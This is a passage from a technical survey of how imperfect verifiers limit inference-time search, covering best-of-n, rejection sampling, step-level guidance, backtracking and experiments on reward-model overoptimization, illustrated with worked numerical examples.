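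The effect of false acceptances is hard to notice when the search draws few candidates. Iyengar proves that they reduce the probability of success by at most n × f(1 − p), since they matter only if the verifier accepts at least one wrong candidate among the n drawn. For example, suppose 5 percent of candidates are correct (p = 0.05), and the verifier accepts 90 percent of the correct ones and 1 percent of the wrong ones (f = 0.01). After five draws, the search succeeds 20.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.6 percent if the verifier accepted no wrong answers. With unlimited draws, the success rates are 83 and 100 percent.

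### When a weak generator cannot catch up

The ceiling also limits how far extra attempts can make up for a weak model. Stroebl and colleagues point out that if a strong model's accuracy on one attempt exceeds the weak model's precision, no number of attempts will let the weak model match it. In the first example, the weak model cannot match any model whose accuracy on one attempt is above 69 percent.

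The weak model can catch up only if t/f is at least the strong model's odds of being correct divided by the weak model's. A model with 80 percent accuracy has odds of 4, and one with 20 percent has odds of 1/4, so t must be at least 16 times f. If the weak model's accuracy is only 5 percent, t must be at least 76 times f.

The condition compares the weak model's search with a single attempt by the strong model, even though the strong model could also use the verifier. It also treats the verifier's precision as fixed. A developer who can make the verifier stricter may be able to raise the ceiling, though this would take more draws.

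### ROC curves and the limit of search

If a verifier gives scores, raising the threshold for acceptance lowers both t and f. The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots t against f for every threshold. The verifier accepts everything at the top right corner of the curve and almost nothing near the origin. Rejection sampling needs 1/s draws on average, so moving along the curve towards the origin takes more computation.

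In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that on a single problem, the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-n depends only on the generator's accuracy p and the verifier's ROC curve.

Different parts of the curve matter at different budgets. The first gains from rejection sampling depend on the part near the top right corner, where a lenient threshold removes some wrong answers while losing few or no correct ones. For best-of-2, accuracy is exactly p² + 2p(1 − p)A, where A is the area under the whole curve, a common measure of a verifier's quality. A equals the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one.

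With unlimited computation, only the slope of the curve at the origin matters. Precision depends on t/f, which is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point on the curve. As the threshold rises, the point moves towards the origin and this slope approaches m, the slope of the curve itself. Accuracy therefore approaches

mp / (mp + 1 − p).

Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling and best-of-n share this limit if the curve begins at the origin and is smooth there. If some correct answers outscore every wrong one, the curve begins above the origin and the limit is 1.

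The earlier example with normal, Laplace and Student's t errors fits this rule. The slope at the origin is infinite for normal errors, e for Laplace errors and 1 for Student's t errors. These slopes give the same limits of 100, 40 and 20 percent as before.

### Precision among the top scores

In Iyengar's result for best-of-n, the success rate approaches the precision among the very highest-scoring candidates as n grows. This can be far from the average precision above a threshold. The table below divides the accepted candidates from the first example into two groups and shows how 1,000 typical candidates might score.

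| Score | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| High | 176 | 74 | 70% |
| Low | 20 | 720 | 3% |

Best-of-n picks at random among the highest-scoring candidates it has drawn. Its accuracy rises from 20 percent for one draw to about 65 percent for 14 draws, as high scores replace low ones. It then falls to 51 percent at 100 draws and approaches 40 percent, the accuracy of the top group, as the search more often finds a candidate in that group. With a verifier that accepted everything in the top and high groups, accuracy would stay at 69 percent.

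If the ten top-scoring candidates were all correct, best-of-n would instead approach 100 percent. Iyengar's data include one case of each kind, both using Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Weaver's top-scoring answer was correct 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for answers selected by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Weaver's top-scoring answer was correct only about 43 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 percent when a single judge call was used to accept or reject answers.

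Accuracy can fall in the three-group example because the ROC curve is not concave. Its slope rises from about 2.7 for the top group to 9.5 for the next, whereas the slope of a concave curve never rises from left to right. Dorner and colleagues prove that extra draws never reduce the accuracy of best-of-n when the curve is concave. Overoptimization in the sense of falling accuracy therefore requires a range of scores in which a higher score is weaker evidence of a correct answer.

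### Rejection sampling compared with best-of-n

At the same average number of draws, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n if the ROC curve is concave. In the first example, rejection sampling takes 3.8 draws on average and is correct 69 percent of the time. Best-of-4 with the same verifier is correct 49 percent of the time, because it often has no accepted candidate to return. Best-of-n needs about 20 draws to reach 69 percent. Rejection sampling stops when a candidate passes, which leaves more draws for problems where none has passed yet.

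The proof by Dorner and colleagues can be interpreted as comparing a random threshold with a fixed one. A candidate wins best-of-n if it outscores the best of the other n − 1, so that best score acts as a threshold that varies at random. Rejection sampling fixes the threshold at the level that gives the same average number of draws. When the curve is concave, a varying threshold lets in more wrong answers when it is too low than it keeps out when it is too high, even if both happen equally often.

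The result applies to one problem at a time, and it assumes that the developer can set the threshold that gives the desired average. It also allows unlimited retries, and in the example about one search in 20 needs more than ten draws. Best-of-n draws a fixed number of candidates and can generate them all at once, which may matter more to a developer than the average number of draws. The advantage over best-of-n also disappears as the budget grows, because both methods approach the same limit.

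Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, the arithmetic dataset of Cobbe and colleagues. For individual questions, they estimated the ROC curve from 1,000 sampled answers and closely predicted the accuracy of rejection sampling and best-of-n. They simulated both methods from the same 1,000 answers, so the close match confirms the formulas more than it tests forecasting. On the full datasets, rejection sampling was more accurate at small budgets and best-of-n caught up at larger ones, though the theorem does not guarantee this pattern for averages over many questions.

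### Why small budgets cannot predict large ones

Early gains predict final accuracy poorly because the two depend on different parts of the ROC curve. Dorner and colleagues prove that even when accuracy is known exactly at every budget up to some limit, eventual accuracy can generally still be either 0 or 1.

For rejection sampling, the proof only requires completing a partly known curve. Suppose that a developer knows the accuracy at every average budget up to 3.8 draws in the first example. Smaller budgets correspond to more lenient thresholds, so this reveals the curve only from the point where f is 0.1 and t is 0.9 to the top right corner. The rest, between that point and the origin, could take very different shapes:

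- The curve could run flat to the vertical axis. The correct answers accepted so far would then outscore every wrong answer, and a stricter threshold would bring accuracy to 1.
- The curve could drop to zero. The wrong answers accepted so far would then outscore every correct answer, and a stricter threshold would bring accuracy to 0.

Both completions fit everything the developer has measured. If the curve must be concave, it cannot drop to zero, and the worst possibility is a straight line to the origin, which keeps accuracy at its current level. But if accuracy was still rising at the largest measured budget, a concave completion can also raise accuracy to 1. Concavity therefore guarantees that accuracy will not fall, but gives no useful upper limit.

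Best-of-n needs a slightly different argument, because its accuracy depends on the whole curve even when n is small. Suppose a change to the verifier affects only how it ranks correct answers against the highest-scoring fraction δ of wrong answers. The change can alter the result only if at least one of those wrong answers is among the n draws, which has probability at most n(1 − p)δ. With p = 0.2 and δ = 1/8,000, accuracy changes by at most one percentage point at any budget up to 100 draws. But as n grows without limit, such a change can move accuracy to 0 or, if any correct answers score that high, to 1.

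Gui and colleagues had shown that a finite set of candidates cannot establish that improvement will continue. Dorner and colleagues argue that this remains true even if the developer measures accuracy perfectly up to the budget limit. Their argument does not rule out forecasts that assume a particular shape for the scores, such as a normal distribution, but those forecasts depend on the assumption. When Iyengar forecast best-of-n performance on real software issues, the forecast was 5 points too high with score tails measured in a small pilot and 7 points too low with normal tails.

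Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in their experiments. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-n results for up to three draws, but their results diverged with more draws. On the full GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well at small budgets but not at larger ones.

### Limiting the departure from the generator

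Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach the same ceiling by treating search as moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones. They limit how far the search may change the generator's distribution of answers by capping, at β, the average ratio of an answer's probability under the search to its probability under the generator. They call this "coverage", in the sense of Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient.

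They define the loss as the accuracy of the best generator that the limit allows, minus the accuracy of the search. For two forms of rejection sampling that respect the limit, the loss is

(probability that must move) × (1 − αJ),

where J = t − f is *Youden's index*, a measure of how well the verifier separates correct answers from wrong ones, and α depends on β, p and s. For large β, the formula simplifies to f(1 − p)/s, which is one minus the verifier's precision.

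In the first example, the loss rises with β to 0.18 at β = 3.8, where the search's accuracy is 0.69. Between 3.8 and 5, the search's accuracy stays at 0.69, but the loss rises to 0.31 because the best permitted generator's accuracy rises from 0.87 to 1. Above 5, the loss and both accuracies stay constant. The search's accuracy never falls, so the rising loss is not a sign of overoptimization. If the verifier accepts fewer candidates than are correct, the loss can shrink in the middle range. Mukherjee and colleagues observed the predicted pattern with Qwen3 models, although their theory assumes that the search is given s, which a developer would normally have to estimate.

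### Dependence, varying errors and unequal problems

The success formula assumes that candidates for the same problem are independent. Separate draws from the same prompt satisfy this even if many are identical, as long as the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer. The assumption fails if candidates share a partial solution, as in beam search, or if the generator sees its earlier failures. Iyengar also warns that duplicate or near-duplicate answers may bias the results at large n.

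For separate draws, repetition matters mainly because it makes the false positive rate vary widely across problems. If a generator that fails on the kennel problem nearly always answers 56, f for that problem is close to 1 if the verifier accepts 56 and close to 0 if it does not. In the first example, suppose the verifier accepts every wrong answer on one problem in ten and none on the others. The false positive rate still averages 10 percent, but the average ceiling is 0.92 instead of 0.69.

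The formula should therefore use each problem's own rates and then average the results. Iyengar found that pooling the error rates of language-model judges across GPQA questions roughly doubled the predicted benefit of repeated judging. The rates also depend on the generator, because wrong programs from stronger models pass the same tests more often. A developer who changes the generator has to measure the rates again.

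Uneven error rates also affect how soon success levels off. Iyengar proves that if f is above some positive minimum on every problem, the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks exponentially with n. If f can be arbitrarily close to zero, the gap is only guaranteed to shrink as a power of n, so success may keep rising slowly for much longer.

Differences in difficulty between problems can lower the ceiling. Suppose the average accuracy is still 20 percent, but the generator is correct 40 percent of the time on half the problems and never on the other half. With the same verifier, the ceiling is 86 percent on the first half and 0 on the second, for an average of 43 percent. The precision of the returned answers also falls as the search continues. It is 69 percent for one draw, but with unlimited draws the search returns a wrong answer to every problem in the second half, and precision drops to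 43 percent.

This decline can make extra draws harmful if a wrong answer is worse than none. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −1, and an empty result 0, the expected value keeps rising with n when all problems are equally difficult, as in the first example. In the mixed case, it peaks at 0.15 with three draws, falls to about zero at 12, and approaches −0.14 as n grows. Stroebl and colleagues give the same explanation for the low optimal number of attempts they found in code generation, where most tasks were either very easy or very hard for the generator.

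## Mathematical results on steering at every step

When a verifier steers a search, its errors can lower coverage as well as affect the final choice.

### Dividing samples between branches

Suppose a search has two partial solutions, A and B, and can generate 64 completions in total. A completion of A is correct 1 percent of the time and a completion of B 5 percent of the time, but the verifier scores A higher. An exact checker tests the finished answers, so the search succeeds whenever it produces a correct one.

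| Samples in A | Samples in B | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 56 | 8 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 64 | 0.96 |

Following the wrong score lowers coverage by 0.49 compared with the best allocation, while an even split lowers it by only 0.10. If a developer knows the two success rates but not which branch has which, an even split gives higher average coverage than following the verifier unless the verifier picks the better branch at least 79 percent of the time. Splitting evenly matters even more if A is not viable, because putting every sample in A then fails at any budget, while an even split still has coverage of 0.81.

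Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Every Rollout Counts*, derive how much to hedge. They treat each branch's success rate as uncertain, with the verifier's score as the best guess. A number κ expresses confidence in that guess, roughly as if it came from κ earlier samples. When κ is very large, the best allocation gives every sample to the top branch. For moderate κ, branch i should get about

(N + kκ) × wᵢ − κ

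samples, where N is the budget, k is the number of branches and wᵢ is the branch's share of the total score. A negative result means no samples.

Suppose the verifier's estimates of the two rates are swapped, at 5 percent for A and 1 percent for B, and κ is 4. The shares are 5/6 and 1/6, so the formula gives A 56 samples and B 8. Moving those 8 samples from A to B raises coverage from 0.47 to 0.62. If the estimates had been right, the same move would have lowered coverage only from 0.96 to 0.95.

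As κ approaches zero in the model, every branch either always succeeds or always fails. One sample from each branch then shows which it does, so it makes no difference where the remaining samples go. A κ near zero therefore does not simply describe a useless verifier.

The formula also assumes that branches succeed or fail independently. If four partial solutions have equal scores and three take the same approach, allocating 64 samples in proportion to score gives that approach 48. Wang and colleagues argue that the search should first divide the samples between approaches, which would give the shared approach 32.

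### When a non-viable candidate scores highest

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse how often a verifier's errors lead a search to drop every viable partial solution. They write the verifier's score as

score = true value + bias + noise.

The true value could be, for example, the log-odds of reaching the right answer. The bias is a fixed error for each partial solution and has a known maximum size. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and independent across candidates.

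Their main case is greedy search, which keeps only the highest-scoring candidate at each step. Greedy search fails if every viable candidate scores below some cutoff and at least one non-viable candidate scores above it. With v viable and m non-viable candidates, this gives a failure probability of at least

Φ(a)ᵛ × [1 − Φ(a + Γ/σ)ᵐ]

for any number a, where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. Γ is the largest lead, before noise, that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one. The first factor covers the chance that no viable candidate gets an unusually lucky score, and the second covers the chance that at least one non-viable candidate does. The choice of a that makes the product largest gives the strongest bound.

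The table compares this bound with the exact probability when every viable candidate has the same lead over every non-viable one.

| Viable | Non-viable | Lead ÷ noise (Γ/σ) | Lower bound on failure | Exact failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 22% | 45% |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 14% | 33% |
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 49% | 74% |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | 2% | 6% |

The bound is well below the true risk in every row, so it can show that a search is dangerous but not that it is safe. The second and third rows show why a verifier has trouble making up for a weak generator. Among 16 candidates, a weaker generator produces fewer viable ones that could score high and more non-viable ones that could score high by luck. The last row shows that halving the noise has the same effect as doubling the lead.

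### Wider searches and wider beams

Joo and Klabjan then let the number of viable candidates vary. If each of N continuations is viable with probability p, the probability that none is viable is (1 − p)ᴺ. Generating more continuations lowers this probability but also adds non-viable ones that the verifier might overrate. Joo and Klabjan conclude that more computation may not solve the problem.

However, the kind of noise they assume does not by itself make extra candidate continuations harmful. In the first two rows of the table, the share of viable candidates is the same, but the failure probability falls from 45 to 33 percent as the number of candidates rises from 4 to 16. With a constant lead and normal noise of equal variance, the ROC curve is concave, so Dorner and colleagues' theorem implies that extra candidates never hurt.

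Bias can make them hurt. Suppose 20 percent of continuations are viable, 1 percent are non-viable but always get the top score, and the verifier correctly ranks the other non-viable ones below the viable ones. The search survives the step if it draws at least one viable continuation and none of the overrated ones, which has probability

0.99ᴺ − 0.79ᴺ.

This is 57 percent for 4 continuations, peaks at 83 percent for 14, and falls to 53 percent for 64. It rises and falls for the same reason as in the earlier best-of-n example, where 1 percent of candidates were worthless.

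Keeping several candidates gives some protection. A beam of width w loses every viable candidate only if at least w non-viable ones outscore them all. With 4 viable and 12 non-viable candidates, when the viable candidates' score lead equals the noise, greedy search fails 33 percent of the time and a beam of width 4 fails about 2 percent of the time.

That improvement depends on the errors being independent. In the kennel problem, four candidates might all add 5 and 3 to get the dogs' daily food, with only slight differences in wording. If the verifier overrates this step, candidates that share the same error can fill the whole beam.

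### Risks over many steps

A search that cannot recover dropped branches must keep at least one viable partial solution at every step to succeed. If it does so with probability 0.97 at each step, the probability that it still has one after 20 steps is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent. Raising that to 90 percent would require a probability of about 0.995 at each step.

Joo and Klabjan prove a general version in which the risk can depend on the search so far. The steps don't need to be independent, because each factor is the chance of surviving a step given that the search has survived until then.

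The 54 percent figure assumes that the risk stays constant. But Joo and Klabjan assume that bias and noise never increase with depth, because the outcome becomes easier to judge as a solution nears its end. If the risk started at 3 percent and shrank by a fifth at each step, the search would survive 20 steps 86 percent of the time. Most of the risk would then come from the first few decisions.

The calculation also assumes that a lost partial solution never recovers. If researchers judge viability from a few completions, however, a partial solution that they count as lost may still recover.

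Discarding a viable branch and keeping a dead one have different effects on a search. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studies searches that return to an earlier decision when a path fails. If the verifier discards a viable state with probability α at each check, a viable path survives m checks with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Continuing from a dead state only adds search time, but with a fixed budget, enough wasted time also causes failure, as in the allocation example when A is not viable.

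### Noise and shared bias

Averaging four independent scores halves the noise, which in the earlier table lowers the failure probability of greedy search from 33 to 6 percent. The scores must differ in their random errors, so rerunning a verifier that always gives the same score to the same text provides no new information.

Averaging leaves bias unchanged. If a verifier overrates the step "The dogs eat 5 + 3 = 8 kilograms a day" because it resembles a sensible daily total, then it will probably overrate a paraphrase too. Joo and Klabjan model this by assuming that similar partial solutions have similar errors. They prove that the total error of the selected candidates can be as large as

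B × √(sum of similarities over all ordered pairs),

where B limits the size of the errors, each similarity is between 0 and 1, and the sum includes each candidate's similarity of 1 to itself. For four identical candidates the sum is 16, so the total error can reach 4B, or B per candidate. For four completely dissimilar ones the sum is 4, and the average error is at most B/2. Joo and Klabjan use this result to design maximin selection, a rule that penalises keeping similar candidates.

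When tree search revisits favoured branches, it can correct a non-viable branch's high first score if that score arose by chance. The search returns to the branch and collects more scores, and the average falls towards the branch's true value. If a viable branch gets a low first score by chance, it may get few further visits, so the error can last much longer. Monte Carlo tree search counters this by also favouring branches it has rarely visited.

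Repeated visits don't correct a bias that a branch shares with its continuations. Each new score agrees with the earlier ones, so the search gives more of its budget to the same branch. Joo and Klabjan expect more sophisticated searches to help if they reduce noise or bias. They don't expect these searches to remove the underlying problem, because the searches still select high scores at many steps.

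Checking finished answers with an exact checker gives evidence free of the verifier's bias, but this evidence can accumulate slowly. In the allocation example, after 32 failed completions of A, the search has used half its budget, but the odds that A's success rate is 1 percent rather than 5 percent have risen by a factor of only 3.7.

### How small errors distort step-by-step sampling

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, ask whether verifier errors must grow with the length of a solution. They define the true value of a partial solution as the average final reward when the generator completes it. The verifier's estimate may be too high or too low by at most a factor of 1 + ε, so

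1/(1 + ε) ≤ estimate / true value ≤ 1 + ε.

Rohatgi and colleagues examine a search method that adds one step at a time. It chooses each continuation with probability proportional to the generator's probability multiplied by the verifier's score. If rewards are 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, and the scores are exact, the method produces only correct solutions, in the same relative proportions as the generator. They call this the target distribution.

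In the main example, the generator writes a string of H letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time. A string is correct if it contains no c. The verifier is exact except that it overrates every correct partial string that ends in the letter a by a factor of 1 + ε.

With ε = 0.1, step-by-step sampling writes the letter "a" 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. After 400 letters, a string contains about 210 a's on average, compared with 200 under the target distribution, a difference of about one standard deviation. After 10,000 letters, the averages are 5,238 and 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The two distributions then barely overlap, although no score was ever wrong by more than 10 percent. In general, the distance between them grows at least in proportion to ε√H, where H is the string length, until it reaches a constant.

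The sampled strings are all still correct because the verifier gives a score of 0 to any string with a c. The error model requires an estimate of 0 for any partial solution whose true value is 0, so the verifier can't score a non-viable partial solution as viable, although it can in Joo and Klabjan's model. The example shows a loss of the right mixture of solutions, which matters for tasks that need varied or representative outputs but is harmless if any correct answer will do.

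In a second example, the verifier's errors lower the reward itself. The generator writes 0s and 1s at random, the reward is the share of 1s, and the target distribution favours strings with high rewards. After each new digit, the verifier gives the value that the string had before that digit. This score is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it is the same for both possible next digits. Step-by-step sampling therefore gets no guidance and averages a reward of 0.50, compared with 0.73 for the target.

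Beam search can do badly even with exact values. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a problem in which one opening always leads to a tiny reward, while the other very rarely leads to a reward of 1 and otherwise to nothing. For strings of length 20, the safe opening has a value of about 0.002 and the risky one about 0.001. Beam search with any width up to 512 drops the risky opening and ends with a reward of 0.002, whereas sampling from the target distribution gives an average reward of at least 1/3.

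Beam search fails here because the value describes what the generator would achieve without further guidance, but the search keeps guiding it. This failure requires rewards of different sizes. When every answer is either right or wrong, the scores are exact, and the search considers every continuation, even greedy search reaches a correct answer. This is because some continuation is always at least as valuable as the current partial solution.

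### What backtracking can restore

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that occasional backtracking can prevent the distortion. Their algorithm, VGB, is a random walk on the tree of partial solutions. At each move it does one of the following:

- With probability 1/2, it stays where it is.
- Otherwise, it adds a step or removes the latest one. The weight for adding a particular step is the generator's probability of that step multiplied by the new partial solution's score, and the weight for removing the latest step is the current partial solution's score.

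The walk moves to an overrated partial solution too often, but the high score also makes the walk more likely to backtrack from it. In the long run the two effects cancel. A finished solution connects to the rest of the tree only through its last step, so how often the walk visits it depends only on the generator's probability for it and its final score. If the final scores are exact, the finished solutions follow the target distribution despite errors in the intermediate scores.

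The walk needs on the order of H² moves to approach this long-run behaviour, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε. The walk may end at an unfinished solution, so the algorithm may need on the order of H runs, or about H³ moves in total. Drawing whole strings until one is correct would take far longer. In the three-letter example with H = 100, only about one random string in 4 × 10¹⁷ avoids c.

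This guarantee requires the estimate to be within the stated factor for every partial solution. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result for verifiers that meet the limit only on average over partial solutions drawn from the target distribution. VGB may then produce most target solutions less often than it should, but only by a factor roughly proportional to H. Drawing more samples and selecting among them with an exact checker can make up for this.

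As with best-of-n, a small average error on the generator's ordinary outputs does not guarantee that steering will work. In one counterexample, a good solution of length H must begin with H/2 zeros and continue with a secret sequence. The verifier is exact for the first half but gives no information about the secret. Because ordinary outputs almost never begin with H/2 zeros, the verifier's average error at H = 40 is only about one in a million. Yet for any algorithm that relies on these scores, there is some secret for which it has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of producing the good solution, even though that solution makes up at least half of the target distribution.

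### How much computation can replace accuracy

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure a different error by comparing each partial solution's score with the average score of its possible next steps. The two would be equal if the scores were exact values. If they differ by at most a factor of 1 + ε, step-by-step sampling over T steps produces a distribution within 2Tε of the target, on a distance scale from 0 to 1. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 1/(2T), which is 2.5 percent for 20 steps.

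More computation can correct larger errors, but the amount needed may grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. Zhu and Lu prove that for any sampling method, the worst-case computation grows at least in proportion to (1 + ε)^(2T/3). With ε = 0.05, this factor is about 1.9 for 20 steps and about 450,000 for 400.

This result is compatible with the polynomial running time of backtracking, because the two papers make different assumptions about error. This result assumes a limit only on the discrepancy at each step, and a 5 percent discrepancy at each of 400 steps can leave the earliest scores wrong by a factor of about 300 million. Rohatgi and colleagues assume that no score is wrong by more than a fixed factor, however long the solution is. Backtracking can therefore keep moderate errors from accumulating during the search, but it cannot supply information that the scores lack.

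A search can also reduce errors by keeping many partial solutions at once. In *sequential Monte Carlo*, it extends N partial solutions by one step and then resamples them, making more copies of those whose scores rose and fewer of those whose scores fell. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that its distance from the target is at most

√(H² × C × (D + 1) / N).

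Here C limits how much more likely any single step can be under the target than under the generator, and D measures the mismatch between the verifier's scores and the true values. The guarantee is loose in practice. For H = 20, C = 2 and D = 1, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 would require 160,000 partial solutions, whereas the paper's mathematics experiments used 32.

Golowich and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, methods that never look ahead need a number of partial solutions that grows at least slowly with H, even if the scores are always within a constant factor of the true values.

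They then tested whether their measure of mismatch predicts how well sequential Monte Carlo works. When the task was to imitate the model's output under a different prompt, a larger mismatch went with a larger sampling error, as the theory predicts. But on mathematics problems, a larger mismatch often went with higher accuracy. A search can reach the right answer without reproducing the target distribution, so theorems about that distribution may be of little use for predicting how often the search succeeds.

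## Experiments on choosing among finished answers

The theorems show that extra draws can make best-of-n worse. Only experiments can show whether this happens with real verifiers at the budgets developers use, and each experiment needs a measure of true quality that the search did not use. For this measure, researchers have used a larger reward model, an answer key, a fuller set of tests, and a simulator in which they chose the verifier's errors. The choice of measure largely determines which failures a study can detect.

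Several studies draw one large pool of candidates per problem and reuse it for every n. If the N candidates in a pool are ranked from lowest score (1) to highest (N), the candidate at rank i has the highest score in a random group of n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The four kennel solutions from earlier had scores of 0.85 (answer 56), 0.80 (147), 0.60 (147) and 0.10 (49). For these, the formula gives a best-of-n accuracy of 50 percent for one draw, 50 for two, 25 for three and 0 for four. The estimates become less reliable as n approaches N because the groups overlap heavily, and at n = N each problem contributes only one top-scoring candidate.

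### A larger reward model as the judge

Asking people to judge thousands of selected responses is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller verifiers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of responses to the same instruction. A small verifier then selected a response by best-of-n, and the gold model scored it. A falling gold score meant that selection was exploiting differences between the small verifier and the gold model.

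The gold score closely followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over a single draw, in standard deviations of the gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected responses and the generator's ordinary ones. The constants α and β depend on the verifier. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Because the divergence grows only with log n, the decline is slow when counted in draws. If the peak came at a divergence of 3, the search would reach it with about 54 draws. It would still keep 84 percent of its peak gain at 1,000 draws, and would need about 440,000 to lose all of it.

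Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and only then ran a test with up to 60,000. The larger test therefore checked a prediction beyond the data used to choose the formula. If quality has a lower limit, the formula must eventually fail, because the quality it predicts falls without bound.

As verifiers grew larger, the highest gold score rose and β shrank smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. More training data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, verifiers of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved verifiers substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not help.

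Gao and colleagues also suspected that two verifiers with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to selection, regardless of their size and training data. They found weak evidence for this. The finding is in tension with the theorems, in which average error does little to predict error at the top of the ranking, but the verifiers in this experiment all had the same architecture and the same teacher. Average error may predict robustness among such similar verifiers but not among unrelated ones.

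Generator size mattered less. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion because its responses were already better. But the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between the verifier's score and the gold score was nearly the same. With only two sizes tested, this evidence is suggestive at best.

If the verifier's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising, as in the earlier normal example, so such noise cannot explain the measured decline. Gao and colleagues think that strong selection favours responses unlike those on which the verifier was trained. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, and the verifier might keep rewarding length even where extra length no longer helps. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

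The gold model, the reference scorer used to train the verifier, can easily score any number of responses, but its scores show only where the verifier disagrees with it. If the gold model's scores differ from people's preferences and the verifier learns the same error, selection can exploit that error while the gold score rises. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Their measurements could therefore understate the loss of quality that people would see.

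### More training data, higher peak

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) re-examined the effect of training data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Their reference scorer has 70 billion parameters, and their verifiers, from a different model family, have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each verifier on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any n up to 8,192.

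This peak grew roughly as a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. Going from 3,000 to 30,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 0.38, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by 0.34, so each tenfold increase in data adds slightly less than the one before. For the smallest verifier, a curve in log M fits practically as well, explaining 99.0 percent of the variation compared with 99.2 percent for the square root. The tests support the square root over log M only for the two larger verifiers. The general trend also held when label noise changed about a third of the comparisons.

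A simplified model explains why returns diminish. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give the selector no information about the quality of any others. If a fraction p of the compared responses is relevant to a given prompt, the selector can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses. If quality is normally distributed, the quality of that best response grows as √(2 log(2pM)). A second limit, √(2K), applies when the divergence K is small, which accounts for the initial rise that Gao and colleagues measured.

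These limits describe the best possible use of the data. They predict a plateau as the number of draws grows, so the decline must come from the particular errors of a trained verifier. The experiment also increased the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the gain that Aouad and colleagues attribute to more comparisons may come from more varied prompts.

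The rise and fall also appears when developers train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), fits the results of such methods well. This supports the general pattern but not the best-of-n formula, which has a different shape.

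### Answer keys

Scoring against an answer key avoids the risk that the reference scorer shares the verifier's errors. It works only for problems with a definite answer, and it does not check the reasoning.

Cobbe and colleagues found early evidence of a decline on arithmetic problems. With their 6-billion-parameter verifier choosing the answer, results improved up to 400 solutions per problem and declined beyond that. They suggest that larger searches turn up "adversarial" solutions that fool the verifier. They had trained it on only 100 solutions per problem, so larger searches could find kinds of solution too rare for it to have learned much about.

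Another of their experiments let the highest-ranked solutions vote on the answer. Voting worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. The verifier's ranking was evidently still useful in a large search, since 30 of 3,200 is less than 1 percent, but its top-ranked solution alone was unreliable.

Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suggest that the verifier may rely on coarse features of a solution instead of checking it thoroughly. Such a verifier can separate typical correct solutions from typical wrong ones but still give a high score to a rare wrong solution that has the coarse features of a correct one.

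In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to draw 10,000 solutions to each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Between 100 and 10,000 draws, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. They tried three ways to choose an answer: a majority vote, the highest score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose from 40.5 to 41.4 percent, a gain of little more than one problem.

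In Iyengar's analysis of the same solutions, majority voting, which uses no learned verifier, scores about 43 percent. The two figures are compatible because the method that improves most is not necessarily the most accurate.

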